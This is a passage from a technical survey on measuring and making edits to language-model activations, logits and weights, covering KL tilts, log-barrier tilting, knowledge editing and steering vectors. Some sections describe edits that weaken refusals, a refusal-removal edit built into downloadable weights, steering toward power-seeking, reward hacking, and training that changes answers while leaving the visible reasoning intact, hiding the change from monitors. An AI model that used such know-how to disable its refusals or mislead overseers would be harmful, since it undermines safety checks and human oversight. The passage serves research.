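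In the two-entry example, suppose the model also uses the second entry when it predicts the token after next, which adds a KL divergence of $\frac12\delta_2^2$. The KL divergence for a whole reply is the sum of the expected divergences for its tokens, so the total becomes $\frac12(\delta_1^2 + 1.1\,\delta_2^2)$. The edit that looked best for the next token now gives a total divergence of 0.46 nats. The best edit over both tokens is (0.52, 0.48), which gives 0.26 nats, and the Euclidean edit gives almost the same divergence. Switching from Euclidean length to the pullback metric would therefore have changed the reply as a whole more.

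*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) provides indirect evidence that the two uses of an activation compete. Monea, Godey and colleagues trained transformers with separate streams of computation for predicting the next token and for storing information that later tokens need. These models scored 2 to 3 percentage points higher on average on downstream tasks than standard ones. This suggests that standard activations hold a lot of information that isn't needed to predict the next token, and that an edit could damage this information without the pullback metric detecting it. The result doesn't show that the edits in *FishBack* do such damage.

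Grant and colleagues describe a change as harmless to everything the remaining layers compute if it leaves those layers' output the same on every input in a stated set. A zero in the pullback metric guarantees much less, because it applies only to small changes, for one prompt and one token. Grant and colleagues also constructed synthetic networks in which an unnatural activation gave the expected output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, or changed behavior only in situations that the test didn't include. They call such cases pernicious.

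The severity of the problem depends on the implementation. Dividing by small eigenvalues pushes an edit toward directions that have little effect on the next token, which could hold stored information. But the formula adds nothing along directions that leave the final activation unchanged, because $q$ has no component along them. On the 8B models, *FishBack* also computes its correction only within the 50 or so directions that affect the next token most. This makes the solution less exact but probably limits the damage.

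A direct fix would be to compute a pullback metric for each later token and sum them, averaging over likely replies. This requires Jacobians from the edited position to every later position, and even one Jacobian takes a lot of compute. Entesari and colleagues' penalty does sum over a whole reply, but they edited final activations, which don't feed directly into the computation of later tokens. *FishBack* evaluated only the next token, as did Wurgaft and colleagues, so neither study shows whether its edits leave the rest of a reply intact.

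### Ordinary activations can be unsafe

Staying close to ordinary activations has a clear safety advantage. A developer's tests mostly cover activations that the model produces by itself, so an off-manifold edit can lead to behavior that nobody has examined. But ordinary activations aren't necessarily safe. If a model often flatters its users, the activations behind flattery are common, and a measure that favors common activations will favor those too. A developer who wants the model to contradict users more often than it ever does now may need an off-manifold edit.

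The edits that COAST rated as least damaging made models answer harmful requests while keeping their accuracy on general benchmarks, which is the ideal outcome for an attacker. The measure worked as intended, which was to preserve unrelated abilities, but a low score does not indicate whether the new behavior is acceptable.

The choice of reference text also creates a risk. If a direction matters mainly for recognizing dangerous requests and the reference text contains almost none, activations will vary little along that direction, and COAST will penalize changes along it only lightly. A density-based measure would have the opposite fault and heavily penalize any edit that moves an activation along that direction, including one that strengthens a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues allow for different feature weights and for reference text from a particular domain, so a developer could include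 harmful requests and refusals in the reference set. They don't report testing that option.

A similar question arises in work on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its grading instead of doing the task. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) studies activation capping, which edits an activation only once it has moved too far in an unwanted direction. The argument for capping is that small, selective edits are less likely to push the model off-manifold. To check this, the study compares steered and unsteered activations at layer 35, using five runs per setting on tasks altered to be impossible. But the unsteered model may be cheating on those tasks. If so, an edit that stops the cheating has to move activations away from the baseline, so some of the measured distance is the intended effect.

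## Editing logits and output probabilities

The output probabilities are the softmax of the logits, so a developer can calculate exactly how an edit to the logits changes the next-token probabilities. Euclidean length fails most clearly as a measure of an edit's size when the edit is to the logits. Adding 5 to every logit changes no probability, as in the three-token example, but in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, that edit has a length of $5\sqrt{128{,}256} \approx 1{,}791$.

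One could subtract the average change before measuring length, which gives a uniform shift a length of zero. But the length still wouldn't depend on how likely each token is. An edit that adds 5 to one token's logit has practically the same length whether the token's probability is 0.5 or one in a million, but it raises the first probability to 0.993 and the second to only 0.00015.

### The exponential tilt

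Let $\pi(y)$ be the original probability of token $y$ and $s(y)$ a score for it. The mirror step under KL chooses the distribution $p$ that maximizes

$$\sum_y p(y)\,s(y) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi).$$

The solution is the exponential tilt from the three-token example, $p^\star(y) = \pi(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for $s(y)$ and substituting the result turns the objective into

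$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^\star).$$

Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $p$, any other edit falls short of the optimum by its KL divergence from the tilt, divided by $\eta$. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) uses this identity to argue that a KL penalty guarantees a finite target but not a correct one. The tilt is the best trade-off for whatever score is used, even if that score is wrong.

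### Tilting whole replies

The derivation works for any set of outcomes, not just tokens. If the outcomes are complete replies $y$ to a prompt $x$ and the score is a reward $r(x,y)$, the objective becomes that of KL-regularized reinforcement learning, a standard way to train models on human preferences. Its optimum is again a tilt:

$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \beta = 1/\eta.$$

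The reward usually comes from a second model trained to predict which replies people prefer. The usual reason for the KL penalty is that a model trained on the reward alone may exploit the second model's errors (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

Tilting the probabilities of whole replies can be a very local intervention. Suppose the reward depends only on whether a reply refuses or complies. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) splits the KL divergence for such cases into two parts, one for how often each behavior occurs and one for how the model words it. Changing the wording adds divergence and earns no reward, so the optimum changes only the refusal rate. For example, a model that was twice as likely to refuse politely as bluntly keeps that ratio after the tilt.

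Policy mirror descent repeats the KL step, measuring each step from the model's current distribution over outputs. With exact steps and a fixed reward, the tilts multiply, so ten steps of size $\eta$ give the same distribution as one step of size $10\eta$. Keeping each step small therefore doesn't limit the total distance from the original model.

Developers usually approximate the whole-reply tilt by training the model, but they can also do it by sampling. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) draws 8,192 replies to each prompt from the original model and weights each reply by its exponentiated reward.

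### Why tilting token by token gives a different result

Suppose a user makes a mistaken claim. The model opens its reply with "Well" or "Yes", each half the time. It corrects the user half the time after "Well" but only 1% of the time after "Yes", so it corrects the user in 25.5% of replies. The developer gives corrections a reward that multiplies their weight by 10 under the tilt, and gives agreement a reward of zero. The methods in the rows below tilt the rest of the reply in the same way and differ only in how they score the opening word.

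| Score for the opening word | Opens with "Well" | Corrects the user |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the reward comes later | 50% | 50% |
| Average later reward under the original model | 76% | 71% |
| Log of the average exponentiated reward | 83% | 77% |

Only the last row matches the whole-reply tilt. Tilting by the immediate score doesn't change the probability of "Yes", even though a model that has written "Yes" rarely goes on to correct the user.

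The discrepancy comes from renormalizing after every token. The average weight of a continuation is 5.5 after "Well" and 1.09 after "Yes". The immediate tilt divides out these averages, while the whole-reply tilt keeps them, which favors "Well". *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proves that, in general, token-level tilts multiply to the whole-reply tilt only when the product of these normalizing factors is the same for every reply. The middle row corresponds to policy mirror descent on single tokens, the starting point of *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026).

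The score in the last row is the soft value, $\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, averaged over the original model's continuations. *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018) showed that a matching token-level target can only be defined recursively, with each token's score depending on the tokens that could follow. Computing this score at inference time requires estimating what the model would write after each candidate token, which a fixed table of token scores cannot do.

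### Which logit edits an activation edit can make

Adding $\delta$ to the final activation adds $\delta\cdot\gamma_y$ to the logit of each token $y$. Every edit to the final activation is therefore a logit edit, but some logit edits can't be made by editing the final activation. Llama 3.1 8B's final activation has 4,096 entries, so edits to it can change the 128,256 logits in at most 4,096 independent directions.

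Suppose we add "buddy" to the three-token vocabulary, with the unembedding vector (0, 0.9), close to the (0, 1) of "friend". A logit edit can raise the logit of "buddy" alone, but any activation edit that raises it also raises the logit of "friend", by 11% more.

Tokens with related meanings often have similar unembedding vectors, so an activation edit that changes the logit of one tends to change the logits of the others. This can be useful when a developer forgets to list a variant, such as "Time" in addition to "time". But to block one exact token without affecting similar ones, the developer has to edit the logits directly.

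### From KL to a log barrier

Bregman divergences are a family of measures, and the smallest edit under one may not be the smallest under another. *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2026) replaces the KL divergence in the mirror step with a family of Bregman divergences controlled by a parameter $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ the potential is negative entropy, which gives the exponential tilt. At $\alpha = 0$ it is the log barrier, $-\sum_y \log p(y)$. Values in between use Tsallis entropies.

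For small changes, each of these divergences penalizes the squared relative change in every token's probability, with weight $\pi(y)^\alpha$. KL weights each token by its own probability, so doubling the probability of a very rare token adds almost nothing to the penalty. The log barrier gives every token a weight of 1, so doubling a rare token's probability adds as much to the penalty as doubling a common token's.

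The log barrier's gradient is $-1/p$, so its mirror step acts on the reciprocals of probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{p(y)} = \frac{1}{\pi(y)} - \eta s(y) + \nu,$$

where the constant $\nu$ makes the new probabilities sum to one. Consider a token with a probability of one in a million and a score of 10, where all other scores are zero and the step size is 1. The KL tilt multiplies its weight by $e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$, which raises its probability to about 2.2%. The log-barrier step lowers its reciprocal from 1,000,000 to about 999,990, so the probability rises by about 0.001% of its original value. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it would rise by about 1%. For the log barrier to match the KL tilt, the step size would have to be about 100,000.

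However, the same step size can produce different strengths under KL and the log barrier. Block and colleagues use a step size of 1 for KL and 48 for the log barrier. The table compares the rare token with one that starts at 50% and has a score of 1, where the only alternative has a score of zero.

| Step | Rare token, score 10 | Common token, score 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.0001% | 50% |
| KL, step size 1 | 2.2% | 73% |
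| Log barrier, step size 1 | 0.0001% | 62% |
| Log barrier, step size 48 | 0.0001% | 98% |

At the settings used in the experiments, the log barrier has a much stronger effect than KL on common tokens but barely affects the rare token.

### Bregman tilting on code and math

Block and colleagues tested Bregman tilting on problems that a model attempts several times, receiving written feedback after each attempt. The usual approach is to put the previous attempt and the feedback in the next prompt. Bregman tilting does this too, but it also scores each token by how much the feedback raises its log-probability, and further increases the probability of tokens that the feedback favors.

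Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 16 attempts per question in each of five rounds. The feedback reported the first failed test for code, and for math a stronger model pointed out the first wrong step. The table gives the percentage of last-round attempts that were correct under two ways of building the prompt. Self-Refine shows the model its own last attempt, while Recursive Self-Aggregation (RSA) shows it four attempts drawn from the whole group.

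| Benchmark | Prompt | Prompt only | KL tilt | Log barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | Self-Refine | 38.6 | 39.9 | 41.0 |
| | RSA | 43.6 | 45.9 | 47.0 |
| MBPP+, hard problems (code) | Self-Refine | 64.3 | 67.1 | 67.8 |
| | RSA | 72.9 | 77.5 | 78.9 |
| AIME 2025 (math) | Self-Refine | 70.3 | 71.8 | 73.2 |
| | RSA | 80.7 | 84.5 | 85.9 |
| HMMT February 2025 (math) | Self-Refine | 55.3 | 57.8 | 58.2 |
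| | RSA | 68.7 | 74.5 | 74.6 |

The log barrier did best in all eight settings, but the KL tilt gave most of the same improvement. On average, the KL tilt added 3.1 percentage points to prompting, and switching to the log barrier added another 1.0. Some differences between the two tilts are smaller than their standard errors. The main results also use only one step size per measure, so they don't separate the effect of the geometry from the effect of a stronger push on common tokens.

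The choice of score mattered about as much as the choice of measure. On AIME with Self-Refine, Block and colleagues tried a KL tilt whose comparison prompt omitted both the previous attempt and the feedback. Accuracy was 69.8%, slightly below prompting alone, apparently because this score is also higher for tokens that agree with the previous attempt. The model repeated answers the reviewer had marked wrong 43% of the time with this score, 30% with the feedback-only score, and 22% when the log barrier was added.

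These are capability tasks, in which a checker can verify answers. The results don't show that a log barrier is better for reducing sycophancy or increasing refusals.

### Steering style with word counts

The word-count method of An and colleagues, which boosts tokens typical of a target style, is a restricted exponential tilt. It divides each token's score by its standard error so that a few chance occurrences of a rare token don't produce a large score. At each step, it adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 highest-scoring tokens among the model's 100 most likely. This multiplies the odds of those 50 tokens against all others by $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, which would raise a combined probability of 50%, for example, to 82%.

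The table gives accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B, measured as how often the GPT-4o judge recognized the intended style. GeDi and DExperts are older methods that use additional trained models to adjust next-token probabilities.

| Method | Reading level | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1% | 56.7% |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 22.1% |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 68.8% |
| An and colleagues | 84.5% | 77.2% |

The prompting figures are a weak baseline because they come from base models, which tend to follow instructions poorly. An and colleagues discuss activation steering but didn't test it, so their study is not evidence about which site works better. Their results do show that the scores matter, since shuffling them among the tokens lowered accuracy on reading level by 28 to 46 percentage points. When the researchers aimed for elementary text but used the scores for advanced text, accuracy fell from 91.7%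 to 9.5%.

Accuracy on reading level was 64.7% with a bias strength of 1.0, peaked at 1.5, and fell at 2.0 and 2.5 as the bias began to override the context. On politeness, control improved but the text was less natural, with a perplexity of 25.9 compared with 18.6 for prompting.

The toxicity test partly measured whether a method could produce toxic text when that was the target. Prompting almost never did (0.5% recall), while the logit edit reached 38.5% recall. The logit edit's overall accuracy was 78.3%, against 76.9% for DExperts, but DExperts had the better F1 score, which combines precision and recall. An and colleagues say the main ethical risk of the logit edit is that a table built for a harmful style works as well as one built for a safe style.

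The 50 tokens most associated with toxic text include "women", "black" and "raped" alongside slurs and insults. Because there are only two classes, a token typical of toxic text automatically gets a low score for non-toxic text. Steering away from toxicity would therefore also tend to make the model less likely to discuss women, or to respond directly to someone who reports a rape.

### What an output-level edit can and can't control

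A developer who edits the logits has the next-token distributions from before and after the edit at every step, so they can compute the KL divergence between the two and shrink the edit wherever the divergence exceeds a limit. The limit has to account for the length of the output, since an average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens.

The edit also needs no access to activations or weights, and it can't disturb the layers that process the prompt. By contrast, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering Qwen 14B's activations toward self-awareness raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 42%. A logit edit could still weaken refusals, for example by making "Sure" more likely as an opening word. An and colleagues didn't measure refusals, so their results don't rule this out.

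The drawback is that these edits don't change the model's internal computation on any given text. If the model is about to agree with the user and an edit blocks "Yes", it can write "Absolutely" instead. An edited token does influence the text that follows, sometimes strongly, as the example with "Well" and "Yes" shows. But a harmful plan may consist entirely of ordinary tokens. A program with a hidden vulnerability can use the same words as a safe one, so a token-level score would not distinguish them. A reward for the whole reply could penalize the vulnerability if the grader detects it.

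Rewarding whole replies may change the answer without changing the reasoning. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers training that rewards a model for giving the same final answer as most of its other attempts. Changing the reasoning incurs a KL penalty at many tokens, while changing only the final answer incurs it at a few, so the penalty favors leaving the reasoning alone. This argument fails if the reasoning makes one answer nearly certain, because switching entirely to an answer with a one-in-a-million chance incurs a penalty of 13.8 nats. Where the argument holds, a developer who monitors the model by reading its reasoning could see the old reasoning attached to a new answer.

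### Rare tokens and rare refusals

Damping rare tokens is useful when their scores are unreliable. If a scoring error gave a meaningless one-in-a-million token a score of 10 at every position, the KL tilt would insert it at least once in about 89% of 100-token replies. The log barrier would almost never insert it. Block and colleagues also prove that a small step improves the true chance of success if scores correlate positively with success across tokens, with each token weighted by $\pi(y)^{2-\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 0$ the weights are squared probabilities, so errors on rare tokens hardly matter. An and colleagues get similar protection by never boosting a token outside the model's top 100.

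The same damping can block a correction. Suppose a jailbreak has made refusal very unlikely, and a developer wants the model to refuse half the time. For simplicity, let one token stand for refusing and another for complying.

| Original probability of refusing | KL divergence to reach 50% | Log-barrier divergence to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 2.8 | 493 |
| 0.0001% | 6.2 | about 500,000 |

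The two columns use different scales, so it is more useful to compare their growth than their values. From the top row to the bottom, KL increases about 12-fold and the log barrier about 200,000-fold. In a related result, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that the number of policy mirror descent steps that guarantees a given performance grows only with $\log(1/p_0)$, where $p_0$ is the original probability of an optimal reply. Rare corrections therefore require more KL but remain achievable, provided the developer can calculate the tilt. Sampling would usually miss them, since a set of 8,192 replies has less than a 1% chance of containing a one-in-a-million refusal.

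The log barrier also weakens reductions in probability. If a dangerous token has a probability of one in a million and a score of −10, a KL tilt with step size 1 cuts that probability to about one in 22 billion. The log barrier leaves it at almost one in a million, even with a step size of 48. Over a billion such positions, the model would still produce the token about a thousand times.

A less obvious disadvantage of the log barrier is that its effect depends on how many tokens share a behavior. Suppose refusals have a total probability of 10% and a score of 3, and a single token with a score of zero has the remaining 90%. With a step size of 1, the KL tilt raises refusals to 69%, whether they all start with the same token or are spread evenly over ten. The log barrier raises them to 14.2% with one opening token and only 10.3% with ten. Real refusals can begin with "Sorry", "I", "Unfortunately"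 and many other words, so the log barrier would understate how common refusing is.

A developer can keep some of the protection and still allow for corrections by changing the distribution the tilt starts from. In Bregman tilting, the feedback is already in the prompt, so the method damps only tokens that are still unlikely given that feedback. Similarly, an instruction to refuse certain requests could raise the probability of refusal from one in a million to a few percent, and a log-barrier step could then raise it further. If the jailbreak also defeats the instruction, refusal remains rare, and the developer needs either a KL tilt or an explicit exemption for the tokens that begin a refusal.

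## Editing weights

A large change to a model's weights may have no effect on its outputs, because two networks with very different weights can compute exactly the same function. Developers still often judge the size of an edit by the length of the weight change, partly because measuring it doesn't require averaging over prompts.

### Different weights, same function

A network with one input $x$, one hidden unit and one output computes $w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Doubling the input to ReLU doubles its output, so doubling $w_1$ and halving $w_2$ doesn't change the network's output for any $x$. The same holds for a two-layer ReLU network of any size.

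Suppose both weights start at 1. Changing them to 2 and 0.5 moves them a distance of 1.12 without changing any output. Adding 0.1 to $w_2$ instead moves them a distance of 0.1 and raises every positive output by 10%. If the same network had weights of 10 and 0.1, adding 0.1 to $w_2$ would have doubled those outputs.

Language models have symmetries of this kind too. Each transformer layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network that processes each token separately. In Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, the MLP is gated and computes $W_d(\varphi(W_g h)\odot W_u h)$ for input $h$, where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function $\varphi$ isn't ReLU, so halving another matrix doesn't cancel a doubling of $W_g$. But $W_u$ acts linearly, so doubling any of its rows and halving the matching column of $W_d$ leaves the output the same. Reordering the hidden units also leaves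 the function unchanged. LoRA adds another symmetry, because doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves $\Delta W = BA$ the same.

The argument from arbitrary coordinates therefore applies to weights, and in one respect it is stronger. These rescaled weights are valid settings of the original architecture, while some rewritings of the final activation need an extra matrix that standard models lack.

### Measuring a weight edit by its outputs

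As with activations, the alternative is to measure how much an edit changes the model's predictions. A small change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights changes the final activation by about $J\Delta\theta$, where $J$ now holds the derivatives with respect to the weights. With $H$ as the Fisher metric on final activations,

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top G\,\Delta\theta, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[J^\top H J].$$

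This is the pullback metric with weights in place of an intermediate activation. A weight edit affects every prompt, so $G$ has to average over prompts, and the developer has to choose which ones. A small rescaling like the one above has length zero under $G$ for any choice of prompts.

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi et al., 2026) derives the same matrix from a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the tangent to the loss, so its first-order term is zero even if training stopped before the loss reached a minimum. A more obvious approach is to limit how much an edit raises the model's loss on reference text, but approximating that increase by a quadratic requires the loss to be at a minimum before the edit, and developers rarely train language models that far. For the usual language-modeling loss, the divergence is forward KL.

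The matrix $G$ is far too large to compute directly. In Llama-3-8B, the matrix that writes an MLP's output back to the residual stream (its down-projection) has about 59 million weights, so its block of $G$ alone would have about 3.4 quadrillion entries. K-FAC, a standard approximation, replaces the block with two much smaller matrices that have about 222 million entries between them:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(S\,\Delta W A\,\Delta W^\top), \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \quad S = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top].$$

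Here $a$ is the input to the weight matrix and $g$ is the gradient of the model's log-probability with respect to the matrix's output. An edit is small under this measure if it responds to inputs that rarely occur, or if it changes the matrix's output in directions that hardly affect predictions.

### Covariance weighting in knowledge editing

Researchers who edit facts stored in a model have used half of this measure for years. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats the down-projection as a lookup table that maps an input, or key, to an output. To replace a fact with key $k$, the edit has to add some vector $r$ to the output for $k$. Among the edits that do so, ROME picks the one that changes the outputs for other keys least on average:

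$$\Delta W = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}[kk^\top].$$

Suppose keys have two independent entries with average squares of 4 and 0.25, and the new fact has the key (1, 1). The shortest weight edit responds equally to both entries, so an average key's output changes by 1.03 times the length of $r$. The covariance-weighted edit responds almost entirely to the second entry, with weights of 0.06 and 0.94, so an average key's output changes by 0.49 times the length of $r$.

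MEMIT (2023) extended the idea to thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit (2025) replaced the penalty with a strict constraint that $\Delta W k = 0$ for every reference key $k$, so the edit does not change the weight matrix's output for those keys.

*Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) identifies $C$ as the input matrix $A$ of the K-FAC approximation. It proves that the output matrix $S$ drops out of the solution, because the edit's output for the new key is already fixed. In this kind of method, choosing the reference text therefore amounts to choosing the metric.

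Researchers have usually computed the covariance from Wikipedia, which contains little mathematics or code. Kwon and colleagues instead had each model generate its own reference text, starting from a single random token. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits made in batches, Qwen3-8B solved 79.9% of problems from GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, compared with 10.9% when the covariance came from Wikipedia. They didn't measure whether the edited models still refused harmful requests. Text generated from random tokens may include few such requests, which would leave refusal as poorly protected as mathematics was with Wikipedia.

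Covariance weighting has other problems. In theory, AlphaEdit leaves the edited layer's outputs for the reference keys unchanged, but *BetaEdit* (2026) found that these outputs changed more and more over 2,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B, often by more than with MEMIT. This happens because the reference keys vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so AlphaEdit treats directions with little variance as if they had none.

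*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) objects to the weighting itself and argues that AlphaEdit's projection makes the same geometric mistake. The two-entry example suggests how the weighting could hurt. If a rephrased question produces the key (1, 0.5), the shortest edit still delivers 75% of the intended change, but the covariance-weighted edit delivers only 53%. An edit that relies on unusual features of one key disturbs other keys less but may also generalize less well.

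Ikram and colleagues use both halves of the K-FAC measure. They train the model on the new facts and remove from each gradient step the components that would most affect its predictions on reference text. The output half matters here because the training requires only the right answer, not a particular output from the edited layer. They prove that, for a single layer, every edit AlphaEdit permits leaves predictions unchanged to second order, but that AlphaEdit also rules out some edits that do the same.

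The table compares methods after 3,000 factual edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Adam-NSCL also removes components from gradient steps, but chooses them based only on input covariance. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Method | New facts recalled | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.1% | 73.5% | 69.3% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 45.5% | 47.7% |
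| Fine-tuning, no projection | 46.8% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| LoRA | 9.1% | 71.0% | 70.8% |
| Adam-NSCL (input half) | 16.6% | 39.5% | 29.6% |
| CrispEdit (both halves) | 80.5% | 76.0% | 67.9% |

The last two rows come closest to isolating the effect of the measure, although the methods may differ in other settings. Ikram and colleagues ran a more controlled test on a small image classifier, comparing several measures under the same training procedure. The Gauss-Newton measure and its K-FAC approximation preserved the original skill much better than input covariance did.

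CrispEdit also used Wikipedia as its reference text and still preserved math accuracy. The choice of text may matter less when the measure includes effects on predictions, but the two studies used different editing methods and numbers of edits, so they don't settle this. None of these experiments edited a safety-relevant behavior.

### When weight edits and activation edits coincide

A linear layer computes $Wh + b$. Adding a constant steering vector $v$ to its output gives $Wh + (b + v)$, which is equivalent to adding $v$ to the bias $b$. Many language models have no bias terms, but a developer can add them. The equivalence holds only if the vector applies at every token position and under all conditions. A change to $W$ instead adds $\Delta W h$, which depends on the input.

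Let the layer be

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and suppose the first entry of its output encodes how formal the text is. The table gives that entry for three inputs under three edits. The first adds the steering vector (1, 0), the second adds 1 to the top-left weight, and the third removes the formality direction from the output.

| Input | Unedited | Steering vector | Weight change | Direction removed |
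|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| (2, −1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The steering vector raises formality by 1 for every input. The weight change raises it by 1 for the first input and by 2 for the second, but lowers it for the third. A developer who tested only the first input couldn't tell the two edits apart.

The third edit gives exactly the same result at either site. For a direction $v$ of length 1, removing the component along $v$ from the output gives $(I - vv^\top)Wh$, which is also the output of a layer with weights $(I - vv^\top)W$. In the example, the edited weights have a top row of zeros. If the layer has a bias, the developer must project that too. Removing a direction from the whole residual stream requires editing every matrix that writes to it. Arditi and colleagues used this equivalence to build their refusal edit into a model's weights.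 Anyone who can download a model can do the same, and the edited model needs no special code to run.

However, activation edits can compute a new shift from each activation instead of adding a constant one. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper et al., 2026) trained such edits and showed that, for small changes, editing an activation before a gated MLP can reproduce the effects of changing $W_g$ and $W_u$, but not of changing $W_d$. An edit after the MLP can reproduce all three. The best position the paper found is after the whole layer, where the edit also acts on the contributions of attention and earlier layers. On average, edits there came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% as many parameters.

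Even so, some differences remain. Suppose a layer adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ to its input $x$, so the output has slope 1 for negative inputs and slope 2 for positive ones.

- **Scaling the output** (a linear activation edit) multiplies both rates by the same number, so the second is always twice the first.
- **Scaling the ReLU term** (a weight edit) changes the second rate but leaves the first at 1.
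- **Doing both** can produce any pair of rates.

Adila and colleagues trained both kinds of edit together, which outperformed the better kind alone by up to 3.8%. They measured task accuracy, not safety-relevant behavior.

### Comparing sites on one scale

Xu and colleagues compared a weight edit, a LoRA edit and a steering vector on two quantities. For each question they took a matched pair of answers, one showing the target trait and one showing its opposite. Preference is the log-odds of the first answer against the second. Utility is the log-odds that the model gives either of the two instead of anything else:

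$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P(A_+)}{P(A_-)}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P(A_+)+P(A_-)}{1-P(A_+)-P(A_-)}.$$

An edit that changes the probabilities of the two answers from 2% and 1% to 0.8% and 0.1% raises preference from 0.69 to 2.08 but lowers utility from −3.48 to −4.70. Utility resembles the total probability on counterfactual pairs that Park and colleagues used to detect leakage. Utility is an imperfect measure of quality because it also falls when the model switches to a third answer that is equally good.

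When Xu and colleagues varied the strength of an edit, preference and utility followed similar curves for all three types of edit. As strength increased, preference rose in a nearly straight line, bent and then flattened. Utility peaked near zero strength and declined in both directions. This held for power-seeking, for a test of psychopathic personality and for ten everyday concepts.

Xu and colleagues attribute the shared trade-off to activations leaving the manifold of ordinary activations. Their formula fits most curves with $R^2$ above 0.95, but it has about nine adjustable parameters for each preference curve. A formula that flexible could fit many smooth curves, so the close fit is only weak evidence for the explanation.

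The similarity makes more sense given where the edits act. Both weight edits change the down-projection of one MLP, while the vector is added to the residual stream at the same layer. If the vector is added right after the MLP's output, it acts as a bias on the matrix that the other two edits change. The main difference between the vector and the weight edits is then whether the change depends on the input.

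Xu and colleagues also varied the training objective. The power-seeking scores given earlier for Gemma-2-9B-IT came from SPLIT, their own objective, which rewards a wide preference gap while keeping both answers likely. The table adds scores for other objectives, including RePS and DPO, which train on preferences between answers. The unedited model scores 1.87 out of 4.

| Training objective | Weight edit | LoRA | Vector |
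|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples | 3.50 | 3.41 | 3.30 |
| RePS | 3.39 | 3.44 | 3.61 |
| SPLIT | 3.59 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| DPO-based | 1.91 | 1.87 | 1.93 |
| None (difference of mean activations) | – | – | 2.95 |

Scores differ by at most 0.22 within any row but by about 1.6 or more within each of the three columns, because the DPO-based objective barely worked at any site. On the psychopathy test, where the unedited model scores 50%, every trained edit reached at least 91%, including the DPO-based ones, but the untrained vector only 53%. The type of edit matters somewhat more on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, where imitating examples gave a power-seeking score of 3.05 with LoRA and 3.58 with a vector.

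The experiments made models more power-seeking, so they don't show that the three types would be equally good at reducing power-seeking. Xu and colleagues also note that they left safety-critical content largely unexplored.

### Turning a steering vector into weight edits

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use a steering vector to decide which parts of a model to change. They compute a mean-difference vector for the attention block and the MLP in every layer. They then consider each attention head and each MLP neuron separately, and add to its output weights $W_i$ a matrix

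$$\Delta W_i = \lambda_i\,\hat v_i\,\hat k_i^\top, \qquad \hat k_i = \frac{W_i^\top \hat v_i}{\|W_i^\top \hat v_i\|},$$

where $\hat v_i$ is the steering vector for that block, scaled to length 1. The edit writes only along the steering vector, and $\hat k_i$ determines which inputs trigger it.

Substituting $\hat k_i$ gives $\Delta W_i = c\,\hat v_i\hat v_i^\top W_i$ for some number $c$. The edit therefore amplifies or weakens the component's existing output along the steering vector. Setting $c = -1$ removes that part of the output, as in the third edit of the formality example, and $c = 1$ doubles it.

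This edit requires no training. Its strength $\lambda_i$ depends on the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the component's average output, and components whose similarity is below a threshold get no edit. With one plausible setting, a component with a similarity of 0.10 is unchanged, while one with a similarity of 0.30 gets an edit of strength 1.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat against two automated jailbreak attacks. The last column of the table shows average accuracy on math, programming and commonsense questions. ITI and AUSteer are activation methods that also select individual components.

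| Method | Site | Jailbreaks refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.9% | 35.5% |
| AlphaEdit, adapted to refusal | Weights | 50.3% | 35.0% |
| ITI, highest safety | Activations | 81.8% | 9.0% |
| AUSteer, balanced setting | Activations | 77.2% | 30.2% |
| AUSteer, highest safety | Activations | 87.5% | 16.0% |
| Steer2Edit | Weights | 88.2% | 28.0% |

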